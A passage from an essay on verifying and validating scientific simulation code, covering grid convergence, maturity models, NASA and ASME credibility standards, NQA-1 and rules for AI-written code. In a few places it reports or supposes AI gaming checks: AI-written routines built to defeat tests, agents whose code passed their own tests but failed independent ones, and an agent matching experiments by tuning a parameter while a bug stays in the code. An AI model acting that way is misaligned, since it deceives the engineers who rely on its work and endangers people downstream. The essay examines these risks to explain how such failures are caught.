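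That comes very close to the strange coding that Roache thought would be needed to defeat a test. It is unclear how much of it AI wrote, because the organisers invited entries from people and their agents and did not separate AI-written entries from the rest. The entrant behind one of the five audited routines described building it with coding agents. People game tests too, but Demmel and co-authors consider aggressive gaming more likely from an AI, and they design their tests so that detecting them would take too much computing time to be worthwhile.

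This is consistent with the first view, because further testing exposed the bad routines. But a tester needs fresh cases that the code's author has not seen, and needs to know who wrote the existing tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose code passed their own tests but failed independent checks. Authorship therefore still matters to someone who judges code purely by its behaviour, at least when the same model wrote both the code and the evidence that it works.

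### Estimating the error in one run

A verified code can still give a poor answer on a mesh that is too coarse. Solution verification has to estimate the error without a known answer to compare against.

Suppose an engineer uses the mug code to predict how many seconds it takes for the outside to get too hot to hold. The answer is 10.40 seconds on a coarse mesh, 10.10 when the slices are half as thick, and 10.025 when they are half as thick again. The changes are 0.30 and 0.075 seconds. The second is a quarter of the first, so the observed order is

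p = log(0.30/0.075) / log 2 = 2

The engineer can now estimate where the sequence is heading. This is Richardson extrapolation. With second-order convergence, each halving removes three quarters of the remaining error. The last halving removed 0.075 seconds, so about 0.025 must be left:

10.025 − 0.075/(2² − 1) = 10.000

An estimate like this is as likely to be too small as too large. Roache's grid convergence index therefore multiplies it by a safety factor and reports the result as an error band. In these units the formula is

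GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

where f₁ is the result on the finest mesh, f₂ is the result on the next one, and F is the safety factor. Roache recommends F = 1.25 for a careful study on three or more meshes. That gives 1.25 × 0.025, or about 0.031 seconds, so the engineer would report 10.025 seconds with a numerical error band of about 0.03.

If the engineer had only the two finer meshes, the observed order would be unknown. Roache then recommends a factor of 3, which makes the band 0.075 seconds, equal to the difference between the two results. Roache chose the factor so that any study could be compared with the familiar case of halving the mesh in a second-order method.

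The engineer should also check that the meshes are fine enough for the formula to apply. The band for the middle mesh is 1.25 × 0.30/3, or 0.125 seconds, which is four times the band for the finest. Second-order convergence predicts this ratio, so the results are consistent. Real calculations are seldom this tidy. On coarse meshes the observed order can be below one or even negative, and different outputs of the same run can converge at different rates. Roache notes that some aerofoil codes reach second order for lift and drag but not for the twisting moment. The index is an error band only in a loose statistical sense, so the true error may lie outside it.

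Computing time is a serious obstacle for the largest simulations. In three dimensions, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells by eight, and the time step usually has to shrink too, so the work grows by a factor of at least sixteen. A simulation that takes a month would take more than a year. Roache's formulas allow analysts to refine by less than a factor of two, but the differences between runs get smaller and harder to interpret.

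Mesh refinement also can't show whether the code is solving the right equation. The mug code with the doubled coefficient would converge just as well. If the engineer's three results had come from that version, the extrapolated answer would still be 10.000 seconds, with an error band of 0.03, but the true time would be 20 seconds. This is why Roache wants code verification finished first.

### Validation against experiments

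Code and solution verification are mathematical, whereas validation depends on experiments. Roache insists that one can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations, not a code as such. For example, a program that predicts the mug's temperature well at 90 °C may be useless for predicting it in a kiln, where the glaze melts.

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem of range with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Their paper is mainly about learned models, but they take the framework from ordinary simulation. They separate four sets of conditions, which they call domains:

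| Domain | What the ice model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Verification | The whole state of the ice sheet, for simple problems with a manufactured or exact solution |
| Calibration | Surface speed of the glacier under steady pre-industrial conditions |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line moved in the first decade of this century |
| Application | Change in the glacier's mass by 2100 |

The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the land and starts to float. Down the table, the physics generally gets more complicated and the data get scarcer. The last row, which the decision depends on, has no data at all. Someone has to argue that success on the grounding line is a good reason to trust the forecast for 2100. A weapons laboratory has to make the same kind of argument when it relies on old tests and smaller experiments.

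The measurements are uncertain too. Roache notes that wind-tunnel data sometimes disagree between tunnels, or even between runs in the same tunnel. Suppose ten trials with real mugs give an average of 10.5 seconds, and the experimenters think this average could be off by 0.6 seconds either way. The simulation gave 10.0, so the half-second gap could be entirely experimental error. This does not show that the model is right to within 0.03 seconds, because a model error of half a second would fit the data just as well. If the factory needs to know the time to within a tenth of a second, it needs a better experiment, and refining the mesh won't help.

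Agreement with experiment can also hide a coding mistake. Suppose nobody knows α for this clay, so the engineer adjusts it until the simulation matches the measured time. In the code with the doubled coefficient, the best fit will be half the true α, and the two errors will cancel. Every prediction for mugs of that clay, whatever their thickness, will then look accurate. But when the factory changes to a new material and the engineer enters a correct α from a handbook, the predicted time will be wrong by a factor of two.

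Roache warns more generally that developers in such a case have validated their model plus an unknown error, and that another team programming the same model correctly will not be able to reproduce the results. This matters for AI-written code because good agreement with a few experiments is probably the most persuasive evidence a busy user will see.

Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argued that engineers can verify codes and solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. If they are right, this supports judging AI-written code by its behaviour. Using a language model to write the solver creates new opportunities for coding mistakes, which verification handles best, but it does not change the shortage of experiments for validation.

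### How far off could the prediction be?

The inputs to a simulation are never known exactly, even when the code is verified and the model is well tested. Engineers divide this uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory, or random, uncertainty is real variation, such as the slight differences in thickness between mugs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, as when the clay has a definite α but nobody has measured it well. Better measurements would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

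Engineers usually use sampling to find out how random variation affects a prediction. They draw a thickness at random from the known spread, run the simulation, record the answer and repeat this many times. Suppose the walls average 4.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, a mug typically takes 10 seconds to become too hot to hold, and the factory wants every mug to take at least 9 seconds. Since the time grows with the square of the thickness, about 2% of mugs will fail.

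That figure assumes α is known. If α could be 5% higher or lower, the engineer should repeat the sampling at both ends of the range. About 13% of mugs fail with the higher value, and only about 0.1% with the lower. The engineer should then tell the factory that the failure rate is between about 0.1% and 13%, and that a better measurement of α would narrow this range. Drawing α at random along with the thickness would give a single percentage in between, which would look more precise but hide the fact that either nearly all batches are fine or many mugs in every batch fail.

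Calibration uses measurements to narrow the knowledge-based part of the uncertainty. In the glacier example of Jakeman and colleagues, nobody can directly measure the friction between the ice and the land beneath it, so the modellers look for friction values that reproduce the ice's observed surface speed. Many friction patterns may fit about equally well. A Bayesian calibration keeps a range of them, weighted by how plausible they are, and the modellers run the forecast with each to see how much the results differ.

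Data used for calibration can't also serve as an independent test, because the modellers have already adjusted the model to fit those data. Roache adds that tuning deserves its bad reputation if the model must be retuned for every new data set.

Sampling takes a lot of computation. Roache mentions hundreds to thousands of runs for the safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico. This is one reason laboratories are interested in fast learned models. Sampling also misses coding mistakes, because the engineer varies the thickness and α but runs the same code every time. A mistake shifts all the results together and doesn't show up in the spread. A narrow uncertainty band around a prediction is therefore no evidence that the code is correct.

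The tests are separate from the methods for deciding how much of this evidence is enough, such as maturity scales and safety margins. Some critics doubt that any amount of evidence could be enough.

### The objection that validation is impossible

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. One reason it gives is that natural systems are never closed. Models always leave out some outside influence, and scientists have only incomplete access to what happens inside these systems. Another reason is that different models can produce the same output.

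They also point out that a correct model's predictions will match the observations, but a match does not prove that the model is correct. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. On their account, agreement with data can confirm a model only partially, its predictive value is always open to question, and its main use is heuristic, as an aid to thinking.

In a 1998 reply, Roache accuses the three of having no feel for how much error is tolerable or where a model applies, and dismisses their argument as "effete philosophizing". Roache argues that "verify" and "validate" are technical terms in engineering. Engineers call a calculation validated when it agrees with measurements to within a stated tolerance over a stated range, and they do not claim that it is true in any deeper sense. In the 2019 chapter, Roache adds that different fields have different standards of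 proof. Hardly anyone would cancel a nuclear waste project because its engineers had relied on Newton's laws, even though some philosophers say that nobody can prove them.

The disagreement was partly about terminology, and it also arose in ecology. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that a model could only be invalidated.

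On code verification, Roache has a much stronger argument. Whether a program solves the heat equation to second order is a mathematical question, so the openness of nature doesn't affect the answer. Roache claims that a code can be verified beyond a reasonable doubt, but admits that a general theorem is unlikely. Tests on a finite number of cases still fall short of a mathematical proof.

The two sides disagree less about validation than their language suggests. An engineer who says that a prediction is valid only within a certain range and tolerance already accepts most of what Oreskes and her co-authors argued. The mug with half the true α and a doubled coefficient illustrates their point about non-unique results, because it fits all the data even though both values are wrong. Their objection is strongest when someone uses a model outside the range of the data, which high-consequence decisions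 often require. For example, there are no observations of the glacier in 2100, and the warheads have aged since the last full-scale test. Roache's appeal to a range of applicability does not settle how far beyond that range a prediction can be trusted.

The objection applies equally to code written by people, but the mug example suggests a particular danger with coding agents. An agent told to make the simulation match the experiment could get excellent agreement by adjusting α and leave the doubled coefficient in the code.

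## How Sandia, NASA and ASME grade the evidence for a decision

Someone has to judge whether a convergence study, a comparison with experiment and an uncertainty band are enough to support a decision, and that person rarely ran the tests. *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Eckert, Mullins and colleagues, 2019), a course held at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, opens with some bad reasons for believing a simulation. One is "I have been doing this for 50 years!" Another is that the work must be credible because it is due today.

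Sandia, NASA and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) have each published a framework for recording better reasons for a decision. All three tie the evidence to an intended use, and the same code can have more than one. The mug factory's heat code predicts how long heat takes to cross a wall, and nothing in its equation is specific to mugs. Suppose a company that makes fire doors wants to use the same code to predict how long the safe side of a new door will stay cool. The door is too big for any test furnace, so the company can't measure this by heating one.

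### Ranking the physics first

The usual starting point is a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT. In Rider and colleagues' version, a team lists the physical phenomena and ranks the importance of each as high, medium or low, according to how much a wrong model of it would matter. The team then ranks how adequately the simulation handles each phenomenon, with separate columns for the mathematical model, the code and the validation. Eckert and colleagues rank validation as high if relevant test data exist and someone has compared them with the simulation numerically, medium if some data exist but the comparison is only qualitative or hasn't been made, and low if there are no relevant data.

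Colours mark the gaps. A phenomenon of high importance needs high adequacy for a green cell, while medium adequacy gives yellow and low gives red. At medium importance, only low adequacy is a concern, and it gives yellow. At low importance every cell is green. The fire-door company's table might look like this:

| Phenomenon | Importance | Mathematical model | Code | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
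| Heat conduction through the core | High | High (green) | High (green) | Medium (yellow) |
| Water boiling out of the core | High | Low (red) | Low (red) | Low (red) |
| Warping that opens gaps at the edge | High | Low (red) | Low (red) | Low (red) |
| Paint burning off the hot side | Low | Low (green) | Low (green) | Low (green) |

For the mug, only conduction would matter, and the table would be mostly green. The red rows concern physics that the heat equation leaves out. Some fire doors have a core that holds water, which absorbs a lot of heat as it boils away, and a warped door lets hot gas past its edge. A convergence study would not reveal either omission.

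A team can also clear a red cell by lowering the importance of the phenomenon. Rider and colleagues give a real example, a simulation of a punch breaking through a metal plate. Their first table had six phenomena and two red cells, both for validation. One concerned how ductile metal fails, and the other the assumption that the plate did not slip in its clamp. After several experiments, the experimenters inspected the set-up and concluded that the plate was not slipping. The team then lowered the importance of that assumption from high to low, and the cell turned green although its validation ranking was still low.

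Physical evidence justified the change in that case. A team in a hurry could make the same change without evidence and the table would look the same, so readers need the reasons behind the rankings as well as the colours.

### Sandia's maturity model

A PIRT covers the physics in outline. For the rest of the work, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed a scale from 0 to 3 for each of six elements:

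- Representation and geometric fidelity: how much of the real object's shape and detail the model leaves out.
- Physics and material model fidelity: how far the models rest on physics, and how much they depend on fitting to data.
- Code verification, which here includes the way the team manages and tests its software.
- Solution verification, which here includes mistakes in preparing inputs and interpreting outputs.
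- Model validation.
- Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs affect the answer most.

At level 0, confidence rests on judgement and experience. Level 1 involves some informal assessment and some internal peer review, and level 2 involves some formal assessment and some peer review. Level 3 involves formal assessment, nearly all of it by independent reviewers. Oberkampf and colleagues suggest level 0 for low-consequence work such as early scoping studies, and level 3 for high-consequence decisions that rest mainly on simulation, such as certification. For level 2, they call for reviewers from outside the organisation in their summary but accept internal ones in their main text.

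In code verification and validation, the levels require roughly this:

| Level | Code verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judgement, with little or no formal testing | Judgement, with few or no comparisons with measurements |
| 1 | Formal management of most of the software; regular unit and regression tests; very few tests against known solutions | Some numerical comparisons, but for outputs or conditions not directly relevant to the use; experimental uncertainties largely unknown |
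| 2 | Formal management of all the software; measured order of accuracy for some algorithms; known-solution tests of some features; some peer review | Numerical comparisons for some key outputs; well-known uncertainties in experiments on single effects, but not in those that combine effects; some peer review |
| 3 | Measured order of accuracy for all important algorithms; rigorous known-solution tests of all important features; independent review | Comparisons for all important outputs, in conditions close to the real use; many predictions made blind; well-known uncertainties throughout; independent review |

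A unit test checks one small piece of a program, and a regression test checks that a change has not broken what used to work. A blind prediction is one modellers make before seeing the measurement. Each level includes everything below it, and a team that meets only part of a level can give itself a fractional score, such as 1.5.

Evidence can lose its value when the code is put to a new use. Good experiments on mugs might justify level 3 in validation for the mug, but level 1 at best for the fire door, because they are not directly relevant to it. The code verification transfers better, since a test of the heat equation is as good for doors as for mugs. Rider and colleagues similarly distinguish foundational evidence, which belongs to the code and supports every use of it, from evidence that a team has to collect for each application.

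Oberkampf and colleagues also cap the scores for validation and uncertainty quantification at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because a comparison with experiment means little if the code is wrong or the mesh is too coarse.

That limit is fairly lenient, because a code at level 1 in both kinds of verification can still score 3 for validation. The mug code with the doubled coefficient could probably get those scores. It passes the straight-line test, and fitting α would hide the mistake in every experiment on mugs of the same clay, including blind ones. Having to fit α might lower its score for physics fidelity, but many correct codes have fitted parameters too.

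#### Maturity is not accuracy

Oberkampf and colleagues warn repeatedly that the scores describe the maturity of the modelling effort, not whether its predictions are accurate enough. In their example, a project has scores of 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The last score rises to 1 when the team starts studying how variation in the strength of welded joints affects the result. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows something about how far off they could be.

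A bad model can get a high validation score. If the fire-door company ran excellent experiments and found that its predictions were off by 30 minutes, it could still earn level 3 for validation, because the score reflects how carefully people made the comparison. Solution verification is a partial exception because its upper levels require small numerical errors. If those errors were large, a comparison with experiment couldn't separate them from errors in the physics.

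To decide whether the evidence is enough, the team and its customer choose a target level for each element and compare the score with it. In the example above, the targets are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so uncertainty quantification falls short by three levels. Rider and colleagues set a target of level 2 for every element of the plate simulation and found that solution verification and validation fell short. They write that when a team runs out of money or time before closing such a gap, everyone involved has to decide whether to accept it.

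### NASA and ASME start from the risk

An earlier Sandia proposal had tied its levels to the decision maker's tolerance for risk. Oberkampf and colleagues left risk out of their scale, arguing that the risks of a complex system are hard and costly to estimate and that tolerance varies among decision makers.

NASA puts risk first. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the latest version of a standard that grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, includes a method for assessing how critical a simulation is. The project team judges how much the simulation influences the decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be, then looks up the combination:

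| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Influence depends on what other information the decision maker has. It is controlling if the simulation is the only information, and negligible if there are ample test data for the real system in its real environment. A simulation in a red cell is a clear candidate for meeting all 43 of the standard's requirements. In a yellow cell, project managers decide with NASA's technical authority how far to apply them, and in a green cell there is no strong reason to apply them.

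The heat code's two uses would fall in different cells. The mug factory can test real mugs, so the simulation has minor influence. The worst likely result is a burn that needs first aid, which NASA counts as a minor consequence. That cell is green. The door company has furnace tests of smaller doors but none of the new one, so the simulation has significant influence. The consequence is catastrophic because people could die, and the cell is red.

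NASA then has assessors rate the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Since the 2024 revision, five of these have applied to the simulation's development and six to its use. The door company bought a code that someone else developed, so the mug factory could supply the ratings for development, but the door company would have to produce its own for use. One factor for use compares the proposed use with the uses the developers allowed for and with past uses. The door would get level 1 at best on that factor, because it is so unlike a mug. Level 1 also requires that anything the model leaves out be acceptable for the new use, and this model leaves out water, so the rating would probably drop to 0.

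NASA does not allow fractional scores. Its levels include some accuracy requirements, so a NASA rating gives more information about accuracy than a Sandia score does. Level 4 for verification requires every model error to be within the project's stated limits. From level 2 upwards, validation requires the model's results to compare favourably with those of a similar system, the real system or a better model.

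According to the handbook NASA (2026) issued to explain the standard, it is binding only where a programme, project or office directive cites it, although NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions. In 2015, Rider and colleagues wrote that NASA's approach did not seem to be enforced, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for analysing reactor accidents. Their criticism predates the last two revisions of the standard.

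ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually known as V&V 40, covers physics-based models of medical devices. Its main concepts, according to the medical-device consortium MDIC (2024), are context of use, model risk and model credibility. Context of use is close to what this field elsewhere calls intended use. Model risk is much the same idea as NASA's and combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Models with higher risk need more evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on simulations in device applications takes a closely related approach.

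ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to a part of an artificial knee. Engineers use the simulation to find which size of the part is the worst case, then put that size through fatigue testing. The physical test limits the simulation's influence, but if the simulation identifies the wrong size, the weakest one may never be tested.

### Margins and uncertainties

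The weapons laboratories also have to say by what margin a system meets its requirements. They use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Oberkampf and colleagues concede that QMU "means different things to different people", but describe it as comparing predicted performance with required performance while allowing for the uncertainty in both.

The margin M is the distance between the prediction and the requirement, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. Suppose the fire door has to hold for 60 minutes and the simulation predicts 70, with an uncertainty of 4 minutes. Then M = 10, U = 4 and

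M/U = 10/4 = 2.5

A ratio above 1 means the margin is bigger than the uncertainty. Here the door would still have 6 minutes to spare even if the prediction were too high by the full U.

The ratio is only as good as the definition of U. If 4 minutes is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance that the door fails too early is about 0.6%. If it is two standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. The method of combining uncertainties matters too. Suppose the prediction is uncertain by 3.2 minutes and the requirement, which comes from an estimate of how long people need to escape, by 2.4. Treating them as independent random errors gives

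U = √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4

Adding the worst cases instead gives U = 5.6, and the ratio drops to about 1.8.

A silent error can leave the ratio looking acceptable. If a coding mistake halved the simulated rate at which heat spreads through the door, the simulation would predict 70 minutes for a door that would really last only 35, and the reported ratio could still be 2.5.

Someone therefore has to judge the analysis behind the ratio, and Sandia has had no standard way to do it. Schroeder and co-authors at the laboratory say that methods for carrying out QMU have developed over time but that there are "still no formal processes" for evaluating the credibility of the result. New internal guidance encouraged analysts to combine simulations with experimental data but did not give them a consistent way to communicate how credible the outcome was.

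Rider and colleagues describe the maturity model as Sandia's response to calls for more detail on what simulations contribute to QMU, so it covers only one of the inputs. Schroeder and co-authors want an assessment of the whole analysis, including whether it uses the right performance measure and requirement and how good its data are. Without one, they argue, decision makers fall back on their opinion of whoever presents the result. They cite psychological research in which perceived expertise, composure and accent affected how credible people found a speaker.

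### Scores in place of evidence

With any scale, people may read the number and skip the evidence. Oberkampf and colleagues anticipated this and advised strongly against averaging the scores, which they compared to calculating a chain's breaking strength from the average strength of its links. They also thought the pressure to condense information for managers could be irresistible, so they suggested always reporting the lowest and highest scores alongside the average. In their example of a system with four subsystems, the lowest score is 0.0, the average is 1.1 and the highest is 2.0. The average alone would have hidden that some elements had no real evidence behind them.

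Later experience supported the worry. In *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (2013), Hills, Witkowski and colleagues reviewed Sandia's use of the model and found that teams interpreted it differently and that the assessments seemed to have little impact. They changed "Maturity Level" to "Level" because the old name suggested a grade, and insisted that the goal had "really never been" to grade anything. They also rejected summary indexes as likely to mislead. They added elements for the customer's requirements and the quality of experimental data, split validation into parts, and recommended that customers and experimenters join the assessment team.

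That is a little hard to reconcile with a table of numbered levels that rise with the consequence of the decision, but Sandia's later accounts do emphasise planning. Rider and colleagues call the model a menu of things a team might do, and expect the team to justify anything it leaves out. In the 2019 course, the assessment is a series of meetings, perhaps an hour for each of the original six elements, in which analysts, experimenters and managers review the evidence and agree on what is missing. These discussions are probably more useful than the resulting score, but harder for an outsider to check.

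*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, by the simulation software company ESRD, says the charts NASA recommends for reporting its ratings are ordinal assessments of process maturity. "Ordinal" means that the numbers give only an order, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good. NASA agrees to the extent that it tells users not to combine the factors or compare them with one another. Calling the ratings a measure of process is less fair, because several of NASA's levels depend on how large the errors are.

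In another Sandia paper, *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, Kelly, Rider and colleagues argue that, with few exceptions, the predictive capabilities of supercomputer hardware simulators cannot be defended. Engineers use these simulators to plan new machines, so the paper is not evidence that weapons or reactor codes are at level 0. Kelly and colleagues also give a reasonable reply to the complaint about scores. They say that the maturity model doesn't replace expert judgement, and that without this kind of structure decision makers have to take the modeller's expertise on faith.

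Rider and colleagues say more bluntly that ordinary practice in computational science largely ignores verification, and that much of what is called calibration actually compensates for numerical error. If so, a framework's most useful output may be a low score, provided someone with authority has to respond to it.

### Where AI-written code would fit

Suppose the fire-door company has a coding agent add the boiling water to the heat code. Sandia's published versions of the maturity model (2007 and 2013), the current edition of V&V 40 (November 2018) and the 2019 course all predate coding agents. ASME's committee counts AI and machine learning among its fields, according to Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), but that doesn't show that it has a rule about who or what writes a solver.

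NASA's 2026 handbook has new guidance on AI that is the model, supplies inputs to the model or automates an activity in the simulation's life cycle. Programming could be such an activity, but the guidance is mainly about AI that predicts how a real system will behave. It places generative AI tools outside the handbook's scope and recommends evaluation criteria from the AI field for chatbots and similar tools that support the work. According to the handbook, assessors need to consider how any use of AI could affect credibility. The handbook also quotes NASA's separate software rules, which define software to include "auto-generated code". That phrase could include a language model's output, although engineers have long used it for the output of conventional code generators.

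Most of the AI guidance in these frameworks is about learned models. NASA asks where the training data came from, whether they include abnormal conditions, and how the model performs on data it was not trained on. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* describes how the laboratory similarly adapted its own credibility process, adding questions about whether the data are representative and whether users can understand the model's answers. These questions are sensible for a network that predicts temperatures but help little with the door code. Once the agent has finished, the solver is ordinary source code that runs without the language model, and knowing what the agent was trained on would not show whether it had doubled a coefficient.

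The existing levels can still apply to that code. To reach level 3 in code verification, the door company would have to measure the order of accuracy of the new boiling routine and test it against rigorous known solutions, whoever wrote it, which fits the view that authorship doesn't matter. Sandia's solution verification element also covers mistakes in preparing a calculation, and level 2 requires someone with a degree of independence to check the inputs and outputs. Oberkampf and colleagues call these mistakes "human errors", but the check would work equally well on an input file written by a language model.

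The lower levels may be weaker evidence than they used to be, however. Level 1 in code verification depends heavily on unit and regression tests that run most lines of the program. A human team takes time to write those tests and usually gives some thought to what could go wrong. A coding agent can produce them in minutes, and may build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code. Sandia's general description of level 1 includes some internal peer review, but its requirements for code verification do not mention review until level 2, or independent review until level 3.

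NASA defines a peer review as an assessment by people of equal technical standing to whoever is responsible for the work. If an engineer at the door company has studied the boiling routine and can defend it, finding a peer is easy. If the engineer only asked for the routine and saw the tests pass, the reviewers may be the first people to understand the code, and nobody may be able to answer their questions.

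## Second view: control the development process and keep a human answerable

People who hold the second view would fault the fire-door company's development process if nobody there could explain the boiling routine, even if the code passed every test. Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so this view relies on the development process for assurance about the rest. Someone trained for the job should write down what the code must do, record each change and the reason for it, and ask a second person to check the work. AI may write code under these conditions, as long as a named person answers for the result.

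Records also help after someone finds a mistake. A test can show that the coefficient in the heat code is wrong today, but the company needs a history of changes to find out when the mistake got in, and a log of past runs to find out which doors it designed with the faulty version.

### What NQA-1 requires

NQA-1, the ASME quality assurance standard for nuclear facilities, turns this view into requirements. EFCOG (2020), an association of Department of Energy contractors, reprinted the software clauses of the 2008 edition in a checklist for auditors. If the heat code came under them, the work would go roughly like this:

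1. The team writes down what the code must do and keeps each requirement traceable, so that an auditor can follow it through the design to a test.
2. The team documents the design, including the physical model, the equations and the numerical method.
3. A competent person who did not develop the design verifies it, by reviewing it, repeating the calculation another way or running tests.
4. Acceptance tests show that the program does its job, copes with abnormal conditions and has no harmful side effects.
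5. Every later change needs a written description, a reason, an approval and suitable retesting.
6. When someone finds an error, the organisation works out how it affects past and present uses of the program, and tells the users.

NQA-1 also covers much of what the first view would require. Engineers who use a program in design must show that it solves its mathematical model correctly within defined limits, and that the model gives a valid answer to the physical problem. These requirements amount to code verification and validation, though the standard uses different terms. The main difference between the two views is therefore whether testing is enough.

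Step 3 requires only limited independence. The verifier can work for the same organisation as the designer, and can even be the designer's supervisor if the supervisor did not dictate the design or is the only competent person available. A cursory review by the supervisor does not count.

Step 3 also assumes that the designer is a person. Suppose the engineer at the door company asks an agent to write the boiling routine, reads the result and signs it off. If the agent counts as the designer, the engineer is "other than those who developed" the design, so the person who commissioned the code also counts as its independent verifier.

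### How the requirements scale with risk

A federal regulation requires contractors at the U.S. Department of Energy's nuclear facilities to have a quality assurance programme, and a department order adds detail. The department's *Safety Software Guide* (2005) explains one way to comply. The guide is not mandatory, and the department has replaced the underlying order three times since, but it shows how the graded approach works in practice.

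The guide sorts software into three levels. Level A includes software whose failure could reduce the safety margin of protective equipment, or produce a safety analysis that errs on the unsafe side. Level B includes software that could give a wrong analysis or a wrong record of people's exposure to hazards without meeting the Level A criteria. Level C includes software that could cause lesser problems, such as a possible breach of a permit. If a nuclear site used the heat code to design a fire door that the site's safety analysis relied on, the code would be Level A, because a mistake could make the door look better than it is.

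The guide recommends the following for software that a site develops itself. "Full" means the team does the whole activity, and "graded" means it may do less where the risk is lower.

| Activity | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project and quality planning | Full | Full | Graded |
| Risk management | Full | Graded | Graded |
| Control of versions and changes | Full | Full | Graded |
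| Buying software and managing suppliers | Full | Full | Full |
| Requirements | Full | Full | Full |
| Design and programming | Full | Full | Full |
| Analysis of hazards from software failure | Full | Graded | Graded |
| Verification and validation | Full | Graded | Graded |
| Reporting and correcting problems | Full | Full | Full |
| Training | Full | Graded | Graded |

The guide applies full rigour to requirements and design at every level, but relaxes verification and validation below Level A. Someone who judged code only by its behaviour would probably relax requirements and design first. The guide also warns that neither a good engineering process nor the existence of verification and validation is enough by itself to produce safe software, and that the work must concentrate on the hazards.

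It also covers legacy codes. If an old safety code never went through an approved programme, a site can evaluate it by establishing its capabilities and limits for the intended use. Later modifications should meet all requirements that apply to the change. An agent's edit to such a code would therefore face more formal checks than the original code did.

### The 2026 order and the AI policy

In August 2026 the department issued a new version of its order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2026), known as Order 414.1F. It replaced Order 414.1E, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2024), after less than two years. Neither version mentions AI. The main changes that affect software are these:

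| | Order 414.1E (December 2024) | Order 414.1F (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the software rules | All software, with a graded approach | Safety software, plus any other software the organisation decides to include |
| NQA-1 | Preferred standard for nuclear facilities in Hazard Categories 1 to 3 | Not named |
| Review of the quality programme | Every year | As needed |
| Programme counts as approved if the department does not respond | After 90 days | After 30 days |

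The basic requirements are the same. Organisations must train and qualify their staff, keep records, and have people who did not do the work check the design. They must still choose a recognised national or international standard, such as NQA-1. Both versions also make a contractor responsible for meeting the requirements "regardless of the performer of the work". That phrase would stop a contractor from blaming a coding agent, though it was apparently not written with such agents in mind.

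The narrower scope could exclude some weapons codes. Order 414.1F defines safety software as, at a minimum, software cited in an approved safety or hazard analysis, and a code that predicts a warhead's performance may not be cited in one. The old software rules covered everything, including such a code, and specifically required sites to track software "important to mission accomplishment". The general quality criteria still apply to all of the department's work, including these codes, and NNSA can set its own policies. Contracts that incorporate the old order keep it until someone amends them.

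Little prompts the department's assessors to ask about AI either. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Software Quality Assurance Criteria and Review Approach Document* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, is based on Order 414.1E and the 2017 edition of NQA-1. Assessors using it ask how a site qualified its staff and who independently verified a design. Those are good questions about AI-written code, but an assessor would not learn from any of the listed questions that a site had such code.

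The U.S. Department of Energy has a separate AI policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It counts code among the outputs of generative AI, makes users ultimately responsible for the accuracy of what they rely on, and requires them to check it in proportion to the risk and the intended use. This is close to the second view. However, the policy exempts the use of generative AI for basic and applied research, and it leaves contractors under existing policies, including the department's orders. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so much of their simulation code remains subject to an order that does not mention AI.

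Rules like these also depend on people applying them well. EFCOG produced its checklist because audit teams had not always included software experts, which made some supplier evaluations inadequate. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from the Assessment of Software Quality Assurance Program Implementation* (2025) reports weaknesses as well as strengths from assessments at five nuclear sites between March 2023 and May 2024. Both reviews predate the widespread use of coding agents.

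### Idaho's rules for coding agents

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Idaho National Laboratory to fit coding agents into NQA-1. The team used agents on TMAP8, an open-source code that predicts how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen, and most fusion power plant designs would use it as fuel. A one-gigawatt plant would need about 55 kg a year, but only about 25 to 30 kg is available worldwide, so plants will have to make their own and track what leaks into the walls. Fusion codes don't have to comply with NQA-1, but the laboratory developed TMAP8 to do so.

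The team put its rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of a session. Most of the rules concern commits, the recorded sets of changes that make up a program's history. Bhave and colleagues match each rule to sections of the 2017 edition of NQA-1. The right-hand column below gives the subject of the corresponding section in the 2008 edition, whose numbering differs in places.

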